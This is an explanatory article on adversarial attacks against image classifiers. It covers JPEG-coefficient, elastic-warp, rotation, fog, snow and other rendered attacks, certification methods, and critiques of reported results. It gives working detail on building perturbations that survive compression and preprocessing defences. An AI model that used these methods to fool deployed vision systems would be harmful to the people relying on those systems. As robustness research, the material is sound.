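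| quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| all four settings | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

An attack prepared for one quality setting worked extremely well at that setting but often poorly at others. Combining the gradients for all four settings, with more weight on those where the classifier still performed well, mostly solved this. The difference between the single-setting and combined attacks was even larger when the attacker wanted a particular wrong label. At a budget of 7/255, the attack prepared for no compression succeeded 0.1% of the time against quality 25, compared with 69.1% for the combined attack.

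Shin and Song's attack differs from the JPEG attack of 2019, though the two are easy to confuse. Shin and Song changed pixels, limited the size of that change, and used JPEG only because the target classifier did. The 2019 attack uses their method of handling rounding, but it limits how much the JPEG coefficients change and works on classifiers that don't compress images.

More recent work has confirmed that ordinary JPEG is a very weak defence. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked several kinds of compression with full knowledge of the defence. They also tested *learned codecs*, which are neural networks trained to compress images. Some aim for realism, so when the compressed file no longer contains the exact texture of a tree's leaves, for example, the decoder invents a plausible one. CRDR is a learned codec with an adjustable level of realism. The table gives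 the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under the strongest attack for each defence.

| Compression used | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |

Räber and colleagues argue that invented detail helps because it covers up the adversarial noise and keeps the picture similar to the natural photographs the classifier learned from. Purification with diffusion models, which are image generators, relies on a similar idea. The researchers tried several ways around poor gradients, including attacking through a second network trained to imitate the codec, and concluded that gradient masking did not explain the result. However, their attacks used only ten PGD steps by default, so the true robust accuracy may be lower. Even the realistic version of CRDR offered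 little protection at 16/255.

Attackers still don't know which JPEG quality setting a website will use. *Towards JPEG-Compression Invariance for Adversarial Optimization* (Soares de Souza, Meißner and Geierhos, 2025) describes an attack that deals with this by searching over compression settings, and reports a higher success rate than earlier compression-resistant attacks for the same amount of change to the image. JPEG compression may still stop attackers who ignore it, but there is little reason to rely on it against attackers who plan for it.

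### Other attacks on frequencies

An attacker working with coefficients can also choose which patterns to change. Sielmann (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense based on JPEG Coefficients*, set separate limits for each frequency and for the brightness and colour channels. Medium frequencies often gave the most success for a given visible change, especially when the target compressed its inputs, even though people notice the finest patterns least. Limiting the attack to brightness also helped, because grey noise is usually harder to see than coloured noise. Sielmann measured visibility automatically, so the exact ranking of frequencies depends on how well the measure matches human vision. Sielmann also trained a network on a mixture of attacks aimed at different frequencies, which made it robust across the whole spectrum and to ordinary pixel attacks. Training on a single attack often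 fails to achieve this. Part of this work appeared as Sielmann and Stelldinger (2024), in *Adversarial perturbations straight on JPEG coefficients*.

An attacker can also change an image by choosing how to round its JPEG coefficients. An encoder would normally round 3.7 to 4, but a file containing 3 is equally valid. Shi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Generating JPEG Adversarial Images*, use the gradient to make these choices. The result is already a JPEG file, so the attacker doesn't risk losing the changes by saving the image as a JPEG afterwards.

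Other attacks change an image's frequencies without using the JPEG format. A low-frequency attack keeps the usual limit on pixel changes but builds its change only from smooth patterns. Such patterns tend to survive compression and other filters that remove fine noise, though they can be easier to see, especially on plain backgrounds. The restriction also leaves far fewer numbers to adjust, which helps a black-box attacker who has to find a good change by trial and error.

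An attacker can also remove information instead of adding it. One way is to adjust the quantisation table, using the gradient to find which details the classifier depends on and rounding those away. The picture becomes slightly smoother, but a person can still recognise the object. Compressing the image again is unlikely to help, because there is no added noise to remove and compression cannot restore the missing detail.

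## How does the elastic attack change an image?

The elastic attack moves an image's pixels, whereas the L1 and JPEG attacks change their brightness and colour. The effect is like printing the picture on a rubber sheet and pulling it slightly in many directions. Every value in the attacked image is a value from a nearby point in the original or a blend of neighbouring ones.

### From arrows to a warped picture

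Kang and colleagues introduced this version of the attack in May 2019. For a 224 × 224 image, it works like this:

1. Give every pixel (i, j) an arrow W(i, j), made of a horizontal and a vertical number. These 100,352 numbers are the latent variables.
2. Smooth the arrows. Replace each one with a weighted average of the arrows in the 25 × 25 square around it, using weights from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The result is the displacement field V.
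3. To fill in pixel (i, j) of the new image, look up the original at the point (i, j) + V(i, j). This point usually falls between pixels, so blend the four surrounding values, giving more weight to the closer ones. This is called bilinear interpolation.
4. Compute the loss, pass the gradient back through the interpolation and the smoothing to W, and take a PGD step.
5. Clip both numbers in every arrow to between −ε and ε, and repeat from step 2.

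The budget ε, measured in pixels, limits the displacement arrows before smoothing. If all the arrows in a neighbourhood are the same, smoothing leaves them unchanged and that region can move by the full ε along each axis. If they point in random directions, they mostly cancel out. The attacker can therefore move whole regions a long way, but cannot scramble individual pixels.

The table shows what each budget allows, assuming the Gaussian weights sum to 1. The last column gives the best accuracy on ImageNet-100 of any network trained against the attack. These accuracies come from the code that Kang and colleagues released in 2019.

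| Budget ε | Typical shift per direction if arrows are random | Largest difference between neighbours' shifts, per direction | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 85.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 83.2% |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 78.1% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 75.6% |
| 8 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 57.0% |
| 16 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 22.5% |

At a budget of 2 or less, the attack can only stretch and squeeze the picture. At 4 or more, the shifts of neighbouring pixels can differ by more than the distance between those pixels. The picture can then fold over itself, so that some details appear more than once.

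### Why a tiny warp breaks a pixel limit

Suppose a black region (value 0) meets a white one (value 255), and the attacker moves the edge 0.05 pixels into the black. The last black pixel now takes its value from a point 5% of the way towards its white neighbour:

0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 255 = 12.75

For small shifts, a pixel's value changes by the size of the shift times the local contrast, meaning the difference between neighbouring pixels. Moving a high-contrast edge by a twentieth of a pixel can therefore exceed an L∞ budget of 8, though nobody would see the edge move.

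| Difference between neighbours | Change from a 0.05-pixel shift | Shift needed for a change of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 255 | 12.75 | 0.03 pixels |
| 40 | 2 | 0.2 pixels |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.5 pixels |
| 0 | 0 | impossible |

An Lp norm measures how much a pixel's value changed, regardless of where the new value came from. It treats a pixel that took on some of its neighbour's white the same as one that brightened equally for reasons unrelated to its neighbours. A limit on displacement instead restricts where new values can come from. It allows large changes in value along sharp edges but none in a perfectly flat area, where neighbouring pixels all have the same value.

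The size of a warp also depends heavily on the Lp norm used to measure it. If the black-and-white edge runs the full height of a 224-pixel image, the 0.05-pixel shift changes 672 values by 12.75 each. The total L1 change is 8,568, which is within the smallest L1 budget used in 2019. Moving the same edge by a whole pixel gives an L2 change of about 6,600, which exceeds the largest L2 budget in the released code (4,800).

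*ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) searches for the smallest warp that changes a classifier's answer. It approximates the classifier's scores as a linear function of the pixel displacements, calculates the smallest displacements that should give a wrong label the highest score, smooths them, and applies them to the image. It repeats these steps until the label changes, which took about four rounds on ImageNet photographs.

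ADef fooled an undefended Inception-v3 network on 98.9% of the photographs the network had classified correctly. The pixel that moved farthest in each image moved 0.6 pixels on average, but the largest change in pixel value averaged 52 out of 255, more than six times an L∞ limit of 8.

Alaifari and colleagues repeated the test with warps smoothed by Gaussian filters of different widths, and counted a warp as a success only if no pixel moved more than 3 pixels. ADef's success rate fell from 99.1% with no smoothing to 67.5% with a filter standard deviation of 8 pixels, while the average largest displacement rose from 0.53 to 1.17 pixels. They thought the 3-pixel limit was too strict for very smooth warps, which can move pixels farther before anyone notices.

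### stAdv, the original attack

Kang and colleagues adapted their attack from stAdv, which Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, had published the year before. stAdv uses the same bilinear interpolation but has no smoothing kernel and no budget. It looks for the displacement field f that minimises

L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f)

The first term measures how far the attacker's chosen label is from having the highest score. The second keeps the warp smooth by adding up the differences between neighbouring displacements:

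L_flow(f) = Σₚ Σ_q √( (Δuₚ − Δu_q)² + (Δvₚ − Δv_q)² )

Here p runs over all pixels and q over the neighbours of p, and Δu and Δv are the horizontal and vertical displacements. The constant τ, usually 0.05, sets the balance between the two terms.

L_flow penalises uneven movement rather than distance, so sliding the whole picture sideways adds no penalty. The amount of warping also depends on how hard the classifier is to fool, which makes it difficult to compare two classifiers under equally strong attacks. The 2019 version solves both problems by fixing the amount of smoothing in advance and limiting the size of the displacement vectors.

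stAdv fooled undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks at least 98.8% of the time. The displacements were largest around edges, as the contrast argument predicts. In a test of visibility, Xiao and colleagues showed people an attacked ImageNet-style photograph beside its original for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. They picked the attacked one 47% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference.

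Xiao and colleagues also tested networks trained with PGD to resist L∞ attacks. The table gives the success rates of stAdv and two pixel attacks: FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, and Carlini–Wagner.

| L∞-trained network | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 48.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet-34 | 14.9% | 13.9% | 31.6% |

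The comparison favours stAdv, because the pixel attacks had to stay within the L∞ budget used in training and stAdv had no pixel limit. However, the attack images were probably made for the undefended networks, since the Carlini–Wagner success rates on CIFAR-10 are far below the roughly 54% that Mądry and colleagues' results imply for a direct attack with the same budget. If so, running stAdv directly on the defended networks would probably have fooled them more often than the table suggests.

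Blurring the image was also an unreliable defence. Averaging each 3 × 3 group of pixels restored accuracy on stAdv's CIFAR-10 images to between 45% and 50%. But when Xiao and colleagues included the blur in the network they attacked, stAdv again succeeded nearly every time.

Later attacks mostly change which part of the image moves. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) describes an attack that warps the colour information. *SSTA* (2023) restricts the warp to the most prominent region of the picture. *STBA* (2024) warps only the fine detail, and estimates the gradient from the classifier's outputs so it can work as a black-box attack. Two of the eleven extra attacks in the 2023 benchmark from Kaufmann and colleagues are also warps. Klotski cuts the picture into blocks and slides each one, and Whirlpool twists the picture around several points.

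### Rotation and translation

An attacker may not need a complicated warp. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017, published at a conference in 2019), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues only rotated images by up to 30° and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. The attacker then has to choose only an angle and two distances. They compared several ways of choosing these values, and the table shows the accuracy of ordinary networks under each.

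| How the attacker chooses | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| one random choice | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| worst of 10 random choices | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| grid search | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did no better than a single random guess. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual images and found many peaks, most of them low. A gradient attack climbs the nearest peak and stops. On MNIST there were fewer peaks, but large flat areas gave the attack no direction to follow. The grid search avoided these problems by trying all 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations, which is practical only because there are just three numbers to choose.

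Rotating or sliding a picture can cause errors even when no part of the object is cut off. Engstrom and colleagues retrained the networks on images with wide black borders, so that nothing was lost, and grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet.

L∞ training helped little on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained network kept 6.0% accuracy under grid search, compared with 2.8% for the ordinary network. On MNIST, it kept 1.2%, compared with 26.0%. Combining rotation and translation with an L∞ attack reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of the two separate losses, which suggests that the two attacks exploit mostly different weaknesses.

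Training on randomly rotated and shifted images hardly improved the ImageNet result (32.9%). Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image raised it to 52.8%. Engstrom and colleagues reached 56% by also taking a vote over the network's predictions for several randomly transformed copies of each test image.

### Does PGD find the worst warp?

If gradient-based search fails so badly at choosing three numbers, it may also miss the best elastic warp. Kang and colleagues gave the elastic attack two to three times as many steps as the others, but said they were "not confident" that even this fully solved the optimisation problem.

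Having 100,352 numbers to adjust probably helps, because an attacker stuck in one direction usually has others to try. Engstrom and colleagues suspected that the separate peaks were such an obstacle to their attack because it had so few numbers to adjust.

Alaifari and colleagues found that training MNIST networks against L∞ attacks protected them from ADef better than training them against ADef itself. ADef fooled two L∞-trained networks 6.7% and 20.4% of the time, compared with 54.2% and 45.1% for networks trained against ADef. The researchers called this remarkable, but wanted similar tests on ImageNet before drawing a firm conclusion.

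Gradient masking seems a more likely explanation than real robustness. Engstrom and colleagues' L∞-trained MNIST network kept 81.2% accuracy under the gradient attack but only 1.2% under grid search. Even sliding the digits by up to 3 pixels in each direction, with no rotation, reduced accuracy to 34.1%. About half the shifts in that grid are within the 3-pixel limit that Alaifari and colleagues set for ADef, so ADef probably missed many warps that would have worked. The two groups tested different networks, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But Tramèr and Boneh's L∞-trained MNIST network also showed gradient masking, and ADef depends on gradients.

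Away from the borders, the elastic attack can shift the whole image by up to ε pixels in each direction. A network's worst-case accuracy over a grid of these shifts takes little compute to measure and is an approximate upper bound on its true accuracy against elastic attacks. This provides a partial check on PGD, which has missed some successful attacks if accuracy under PGD is higher than accuracy on the grid.

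This uncertainty affects the 2023 results, where the networks most robust to elastic attacks had little or no robustness to L∞ attacks.

| Network | L∞ attack, 4/255 | Elastic attack |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 0.0% | 42.5% |
| ViT-base, L∞-trained | 57.1% | 26.3% |
| ResNet-50, L2-trained | 34.1% | 11.9% |
| ResNet-50, L∞-trained | 38.9% | 11.8% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.0% | 4.4% |

The networks differ in size and design as well as training, so the table can't show that L∞ training hurts. Among the three ResNet-50s, both kinds of Lp training helped somewhat against elastic attacks. A large modern network may handle warps well because it has learned from many more poses and shapes, yet still be just as sensitive to faint noise. The 42.5% may also be too high, since it comes from PGD alone. Kang and colleagues found that training directly against the elastic attack at large budgets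 lowered accuracy against every other attack they tried.

### Proving that no warp works

A *certificate* proves that no allowed warp can change the classifier's answer, which avoids the search problem. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) produced the first certificates for general displacement fields. It lets the attacker move each pixel by up to δ, and can also require the displacements of neighbouring pixels to stay within γ of each other.

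The method first computes the lowest and highest value each pixel could take. With bilinear interpolation, these extremes always lie on the boundary of the area a pixel can reach within each grid square, so the method only needs to check a short list of points. It then passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. If the correct label is guaranteed to have the highest score at the end, no warp within the limits can fool the classifier.

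Edges make this difficult because pixels there can take a wide range of values. In the black-and-white example, the last black pixel can take any value from 0 to 127.5 if δ is 0.5. Treating every pixel separately also includes impossible images, in which neighbouring pixels move in opposite directions. Ruoss and colleagues therefore added equations linking each pixel's value to its displacement, which lets the proof use the smoothness limit γ. For a PGD-trained MNIST network with δ at 0.4, the faster of their two methods certified 6% of images without a smoothness limit and 77% with γ at 0.001, which allows only extremely smooth warps.

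The certificates cover only small displacements, with δ at most 0.5 in the main tests. Certifying a CIFAR-10 network with 108,000 neurons took an average of 446 seconds per image with the more precise method, or 1,168 seconds with a smoothness limit. Ruoss and colleagues did not certify any ImageNet networks, because the existing ones were either not provably robust or very inaccurate.

Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2021), in *DeformRS*, reached ImageNet with *randomised smoothing*. Their classifier averages a network's predictions over many randomly warped copies of an image. A slightly different warp produces a similar collection of copies, so it can change the average only a little. If the random displacements are spread evenly between −λ and λ, the answer stays the same for every displacement field ψ with

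‖ψ‖₁ ≤ λ (p_A − p_B)

where p_A is the average probability of the winning label and p_B that of the runner-up. Normally distributed displacements give a similar guarantee in terms of the L2 norm.

These norms apply to the whole field, so each pixel can move only very slightly. Sliding a 224 × 224 image by one pixel gives a field with an L2 length of 224 pixels. A certificate that allowed a length of 22 would cover a slide of only about a tenth of a pixel. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that the general version may cover only warps too small to see.

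Certificates for simple movements can be much larger because the randomness applies to only a few numbers, or just the angle for a rotation. If λ is 20°, p_A is 0.8 and p_B is 0.1, the guarantee covers every rotation up to 20° × (0.8 − 0.1) = 14°. Alfarra and colleagues certified the correct answer for all rotations up to 10° on 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images and 39% of ImageNet images. The guarantee applies to the averaged classifier, not the original network. Each certificate is estimated from 100,000 random copies of the image and has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

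An elastic warp of several pixels is too large for either general method and too varied to describe with an angle and two distances. Another version of DeformRS comes closest to covering it. This version builds the displacement field from a few smooth cosine waves, like the coarse patterns in JPEG. It can certify robustness to smooth bending as well as rotation, but only for fields that those waves can describe.

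## How do fog and other rendered attacks change an image?

The fog attack draws a layer of fog over the photograph and uses gradients to set how thick the fog is in each place. It is one of several *rendered* attacks, which use computer graphics to draw something on the image, such as snow, wood grain or coloured polygons.

### Drawing random fog

The fog comes from the *diamond-square algorithm*, a 1982 method for drawing random landscapes. It fills a square grid with numbers, starting from the corners and repeatedly halving the spacing. In a fog map, a higher number means thicker fog. The version below joins opposite edges of the grid, so the first and last rows match, as do the first and last columns. On a 5 × 5 grid whose corners are all 0, it works like this:

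1. Find the centre of the square by averaging the four corners and adding a random offset. The average is 0 and the offset is +8, so the centre is 8.
2. Find the middle of each edge by averaging its four nearest known points and adding an offset. Each midpoint lies between two corners. Because the edges join, it also has the centre on both of its other sides, so the average is (0 + 0 + 8 + 8)/4 = 4. An offset of −4 makes the top and bottom midpoints 0, and an offset of +4 makes the left and right ones 8.
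3. Halve the spacing and reduce the range of the offsets, here from ±8 to ±2. The grid now consists of four small squares, each with corners that average 4. Repeating step 1 with offsets of +2 on the left and −2 on the right gives centres of 6 and 2.
4. Repeat step 2 for the remaining points. For example, the point between the top left corner and the top midpoint has neighbours of 0, 0, 6 and 6, which average 3. An offset of −1 makes it 2.

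| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| Row 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The last step rescales the map to run from 0 to 1, here by dividing every value by 8. The result is a bank of fog across the middle of the picture. The early offsets create broad banks like this one, and the later, smaller ones add wisps.

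ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, uses this kind of fog. It tests classifiers on ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and bad weather, with no attacker involved. YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes a version of its code, which draws the joined-edge map described above. ImageNet-C then blends the map F with the photograph x:

x′ = (x + s·F) · m / (m + s)

Here pixel values run from 0 to 1, s is the strength of the fog, and m is the brightest value in the photograph. At the mildest setting, s is 1.5, so for a photograph that contains pure white (m = 1), the formula becomes x′ = 0.4x + 0.6F. The photograph loses 60% of its contrast everywhere, even where there is no fog. A white object in a gap in the fog turns dark grey, which would not happen in real fog.

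### Turning the fog into an attack

The fog attack replaces the random offsets with latent variables that gradient descent can adjust. This is easy because, before rescaling, every value in the map is a weighted sum of the offsets. On the 5 × 5 grid, raising the first offset by 1 adds between 0.375 and 1 to every value except the corners. Raising one of the offsets from step 4 changes only one point (and its copy on the opposite edge, if it has one).

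A 224 × 224 photograph needs a 256 × 256 map, because the algorithm works with powers of two. Of the map's 65,535 offsets, three quarters come from the last halving and affect at most five pixels each. An attacker who controls all the offsets can therefore move whole banks of fog and hide grain inside them, but the grain has to be faint because the last offsets are small.

The budget ε means different things in different versions of the attack. In the 2023 version, Kaufmann and colleagues use ε to limit the latent variables, with values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 for low, medium and high strength. In the code that Kang and colleagues released in 2019, ε ranges from 128 to 8,192 and probably sets the thickness of the fog. The 2020 version of the *Unforeseen Adversaries* paper states that the latent space for fog, snow and Gabor noise does not depend on ε, and it uses a step size for these attacks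 that is also independent of ε.

If ε replaces s in the ImageNet-C formula, on the 0-to-255 scale, the mildest ImageNet-C fog corresponds to a budget ε of about 380, and a budget of 8,192 would leave only 3% of the photograph's contrast. The best fog-trained network still had 64.7% accuracy at that budget, perhaps because a network can use differences too faint for a person to see.

The rule for choosing budgets also suggests that the thickest fog was hard for people to see through. The 2020 version raised each budget until the best accuracy fell below 25% or the images confused people. Accuracy against fog stayed far above 25%, so confusion presumably set the limit. The 2023 human labelling study covered only the eight core attacks and did not test fog.

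### Snow, Gabor noise and other rendered attacks

The snow attack adds small bright streaks to the image. In the 2020 version, the attacker adjusts their brightness and direction, so flakes can fall at different angles, whereas ImageNet-C's random snow all falls at one angle. It was difficult to make the rendering both fast and differentiable, and the solution relied on drawing the flakes' brightnesses from an exponential distribution, which makes most flakes faint and a few bright. The 2023 version starts with a mostly empty grid, runs a filter over it to turn each non-zero entry into a flake, and optimises only those entries. In the 2020 examples, optimised snow with a few faint flakes in the right places did more damage than heavier random snow.

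Gabor noise covers the image with a texture of overlapping ripples. Each ripple is a *Gabor kernel*, a wave that fades out with distance from its centre:

g(x, y) = K · exp(−πa²(x² + y²)) · cos(2πf(x cos ω + y sin ω))

K is the height of the wave, a sets how quickly it fades, f is its frequency and ω is its direction. The 2020 attack adjusts properties such as the wave's direction and how quickly it fades. The 2023 attack instead adjusts the sparse grid of numbers that determines where the ripples go and how strong they are. Both can produce very different textures, some like woven cloth and others like fingerprints.

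The other rendered attacks among the 2023 core eight are simpler. Wood overlays concentric rings, drawn by applying a sine function to the distance from a centre, and adjusts the function's inputs. Glitch turns the image grey, cuts it into horizontal bars and shifts the colour channels separately within each bar. Kaleidoscope overlays randomly coloured polygons and adjusts their fill colour and the brightness of their borders. Pixel divides the image into blocks and adjusts how far each block fades towards its average colour.

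Several of the eleven extra attacks also draw over the image or blend something into it. Polkadot adjusts the sizes of coloured circles, and Prison draws grey bars and changes only the pixels inside them. Texture whitens everything except the edges of objects. Mix blends in a photograph of a different class. An even blend of a dog and a teapot has no single correct label, so Mix is the attack most likely to change the true label.

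### Random and optimised distortions

With rendered attacks, researchers can compare random and worst-case versions of the same distortion. Kaufmann and colleagues did this for their eight core attacks, first leaving the latent variables at random values and then optimising them. The table shows the average accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks.

| Training | Unaltered images | Random distortion | Optimised distortion |
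|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 76.1% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| against L2 attacks | 56.1% | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| against L∞ attacks | 54.5% | 40.6% | 10.0% |

The ordinary network did worst on optimised distortions but best on random ones, because it was more accurate on unaltered images to begin with. Random distortion reduced each network's accuracy by about a quarter (27% for the ordinary network, 23% for the L2-trained one and 26% for the L∞-trained one). Adversarial training therefore hardly helped the networks cope with a typical distortion, and it lowered their accuracy on unaltered images.

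Optimisation reverses the order of the two networks because it searches for the worst image in the perturbation set. Adversarial training reduces how much many small changes can raise the loss when they act together. Under optimised attacks, the L2-trained network kept a quarter of its normal accuracy, while the ordinary network kept about 2%.

Training on randomly altered images had the opposite effect. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered copies of each photograph, reached 59.1% on random distortions but only 3.5% on optimised ones. AugMix also lowered the error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 65.7, whereas the L2-trained network scored 89.0. A good result on ImageNet-C therefore doesn't reliably predict how a network will do against an attacker.

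Results differ greatly between attacks, which the averages don't show. In a separate test on 1,000 images, Kaufmann and colleagues compared random distortions with ones optimised against the ResNet-50 and against a small vision transformer. The attacks were apparently weaker than in the main test, since the ResNet-50 kept an average accuracy of 13.2% under them.

| Attack on an ordinary ResNet-50 | Random | Optimised on another network | Optimised on this network |
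|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 74.8% | 38.1% | 3.1% |
| Pixel | 74.1% | 53.3% | 4.8% |
| Glitch | 55.8% | 30.1% | 10.0% |
| Wood | 55.7% | 57.7% | 30.8% |
| Gabor | 47.7% | 37.7% | 30.4% |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3% | 5.4% | 4.3% |

The network's accuracy on unaltered images was 75.2%, so random snow did almost no harm, but optimised snow was the most damaging attack in the table. Kaleidoscope's random polygons reduced accuracy to 6.3% without optimisation, so optimising them could lower it little further. The vision transformer kept 47.7% accuracy on the same random polygons. A low score on Kaleidoscope may therefore just mean that a network handles clutter badly, and is weak evidence of vulnerability to carefully chosen changes.

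Trying many random distortions is a poor substitute for using gradients. In the test mentioned earlier, 1,000 random tries per image did far less damage than a gradient search, roughly as expected with so many latent variables. Suppose a fog map has 65,535 offsets that matter equally, and each can move up or down by the same small amount. A gradient search moves them all in the harmful direction. In a random draw, the harmful and helpful movements mostly cancel out, leaving a typical net effect of 1/√65,535, or about 1/256, of the maximum. The best of 1,000 draws has about 3.2 times that effect, still only 1.3% of the maximum.

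In practice, the early offsets matter more than the late ones, which should help random search somewhat. When an attack has very few variables, gradients can lose their advantage over random search. In the rotation and translation tests in the last section, the attacker had only three numbers to choose, and ten random guesses worked better than 200 gradient steps.

### Fog over aerial photographs

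Aerial and satellite photographs often contain haze or cloud, so an attack that adds fog to them can look natural. In April 2026, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues introduced FogFool, a fog attack on classifiers that label such photographs by land use, in *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*. They tested it on eight networks and two datasets: UC Merced, which has 21 classes such as "harbor" and "golf course", and NWPU-RESISC45, which has 45. They removed the "cloud" class from NWPU-RESISC45 because adding fog could make "cloud" a correct label.

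FogFool starts with *Perlin noise*, another standard way to draw clouds. The procedure lays a grid over the image and places an arrow with a random direction at each grid point. For each pixel, it takes the four surrounding grid points and multiplies each arrow by the displacement from that grid point to the pixel (a dot product). It then blends the four results smoothly. FogFool adds up six layers of this noise, each with twice the detail and half the strength of the one before, to get a fog mask C. At the default settings, the blended image is

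x′ = 0.4x + 0.48C + 0.12

The photograph keeps 40% of its contrast, the same as in ImageNet-C's mildest fog. Most of the networks kept over 90% of their normal accuracy in unoptimised fog of this density.

FogFool changes the values in the fog mask directly and leaves the arrows fixed. It takes 20 steps, each of which moves every value in the mask up or down by 1/255 and then slightly blurs the mask. Apart from the blurring, the mask can change by at most 20/255, which the blend reduces to 9.6/255 in the final image, close to a common L∞ budget of 8/255. Because the fog has also reduced the photograph's contrast to 40%, the change is as large relative to the remaining detail as one of 24/255 on a clear photograph. FogFool is therefore closer to a smoothed L∞ attack on a foggy photograph than to an attack that rearranges the fog. Fractional Brownian Motion, one of the extra attacks in the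 2023 benchmark, does optimise the arrows.

The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on photographs that the networks originally classified correctly. For the transfer tests, Zhuang and colleagues optimised each image against three networks and tested it on the other five. TI-FGSM, which blurs the gradient before each step, was the best of the seven pixel attacks they compared.

| Test | UC Merced | NWPU-RESISC45 |
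|---|---|---|
| FogFool, any wrong label | 96.8% | 99.96% |
| PGD, any wrong label | 99.8% | 99.97% |
| FogFool, a chosen wrong label | 97.7% | 99.9% |
| FogFool, transfer to five networks | 51.6% | 83.7% |
| TI-FGSM, transfer to five networks | 50.6% | 76.3% |
| FogFool, transfer without AlexNet | 53.4% | 86.0% |
| TI-FGSM, transfer without AlexNet | 58.4% | 83.2% |

Zhuang and colleagues emphasise how well FogFool transfers between networks, and attribute this to the smooth, large-scale structure of fog, which they say disturbs features that different networks share. But much of its lead comes from AlexNet, the oldest of the networks. Without it, FogFool's lead on NWPU-RESISC45 shrinks to about three percentage points, and on UC Merced it falls behind TI-FGSM. Smoothness probably helps, since both leading attacks use blurring. Measuring how much the fog itself contributes would require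 running the pixel attacks on photographs with the same fog already added.

FogFool also remained fairly effective when the defender processed the images before classifying them. JPEG compression at quality 50 reduced its success rate on a ResNet-50 to 30.1%, compared with 28.1% for AutoAttack and 21.6% for PGD. The difference was much larger for a defence that discards half of the pixels at random and fills them in smoothly. FogFool succeeded 68.3% of the time against this defence on a DenseNet-121, compared with 22.8% for AutoAttack and 23.8% for PGD. FogFool's repeated blurring can explain much of this. A change made in the first step passes through the blur 20 times, which is like a single blur with a standard deviation of about 3 pixels, so there is less fine noise for the defence to remove.

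### How close is digital fog to real weather?

All of the FogFool tests added fog digitally, by editing the image file. An attacker who can edit the file could also use an ordinary pixel attack, but with fog, a person checking the photograph may see nothing suspicious even though the change is large.

The 2020 version of the *Unforeseen Adversaries* paper presents its fog attack as a stricter test than random fog for self-driving cars that must work in bad weather. But no attacker can arrange real fog to match thousands of optimised offsets, and the calculation above suggests that natural fog would almost never match them by chance. A network that withstands the attack may well cope with ordinary fog of the same kind and thickness, but one that fails could still be quite reliable in ordinary fog, as the gap between random and optimised snow shows.

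The drawing is also simpler than real fog. In the standard model of haze, the colour that reaches the camera from an object is

x′ = t·x + A(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd)

where A is the colour of the haze, β is its density and d is the distance to the object. If β is 0.02 per metre, an object 10 metres away keeps 82% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 14%. A diamond-square map ignores distance, so it can put thick fog over a nearby dog and thin fog over the hills behind it. This matters less for aerial photographs, where everything on the ground is about equally far from the camera.

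*AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) bases an attack on this model and tests it on ImageNet photographs. An ordinary photograph doesn't record how far away each object is, so an attacker has to estimate the distances or choose t freely. If t is chosen freely, the haze can again be thick where real haze would be thin.

Other weather attacks have mostly used simple imitations. Zhuang and colleagues describe a 2023 attack that used snow, fog, shadows and sun flares against systems that detect objects from the air, and criticise its artificial-looking circles and triangles. A 2025 attack on satellite-image classifiers used clouds made from Perlin noise. It used evolutionary search, a form of guided trial and error, to choose the cloud settings, so it needed no gradients from the classifier.

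Weather is harder to fake in a video than in a single photograph. Schmalfuss (2023), in *Distracting Downpour*, studied attacks that use snow, rain and fog against programs that estimate motion between video frames. Snowflakes have to disappear when they pass behind objects, and nearby flakes should appear to fall farther between frames than distant ones. A patch of fog between two objects has to stay there when the camera moves. The 2019 fog attack optimises a separate map for each photograph, so applying it to each frame of a video could make the fog change shape from one frame to the next.

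## Does training against one attack protect against the others?

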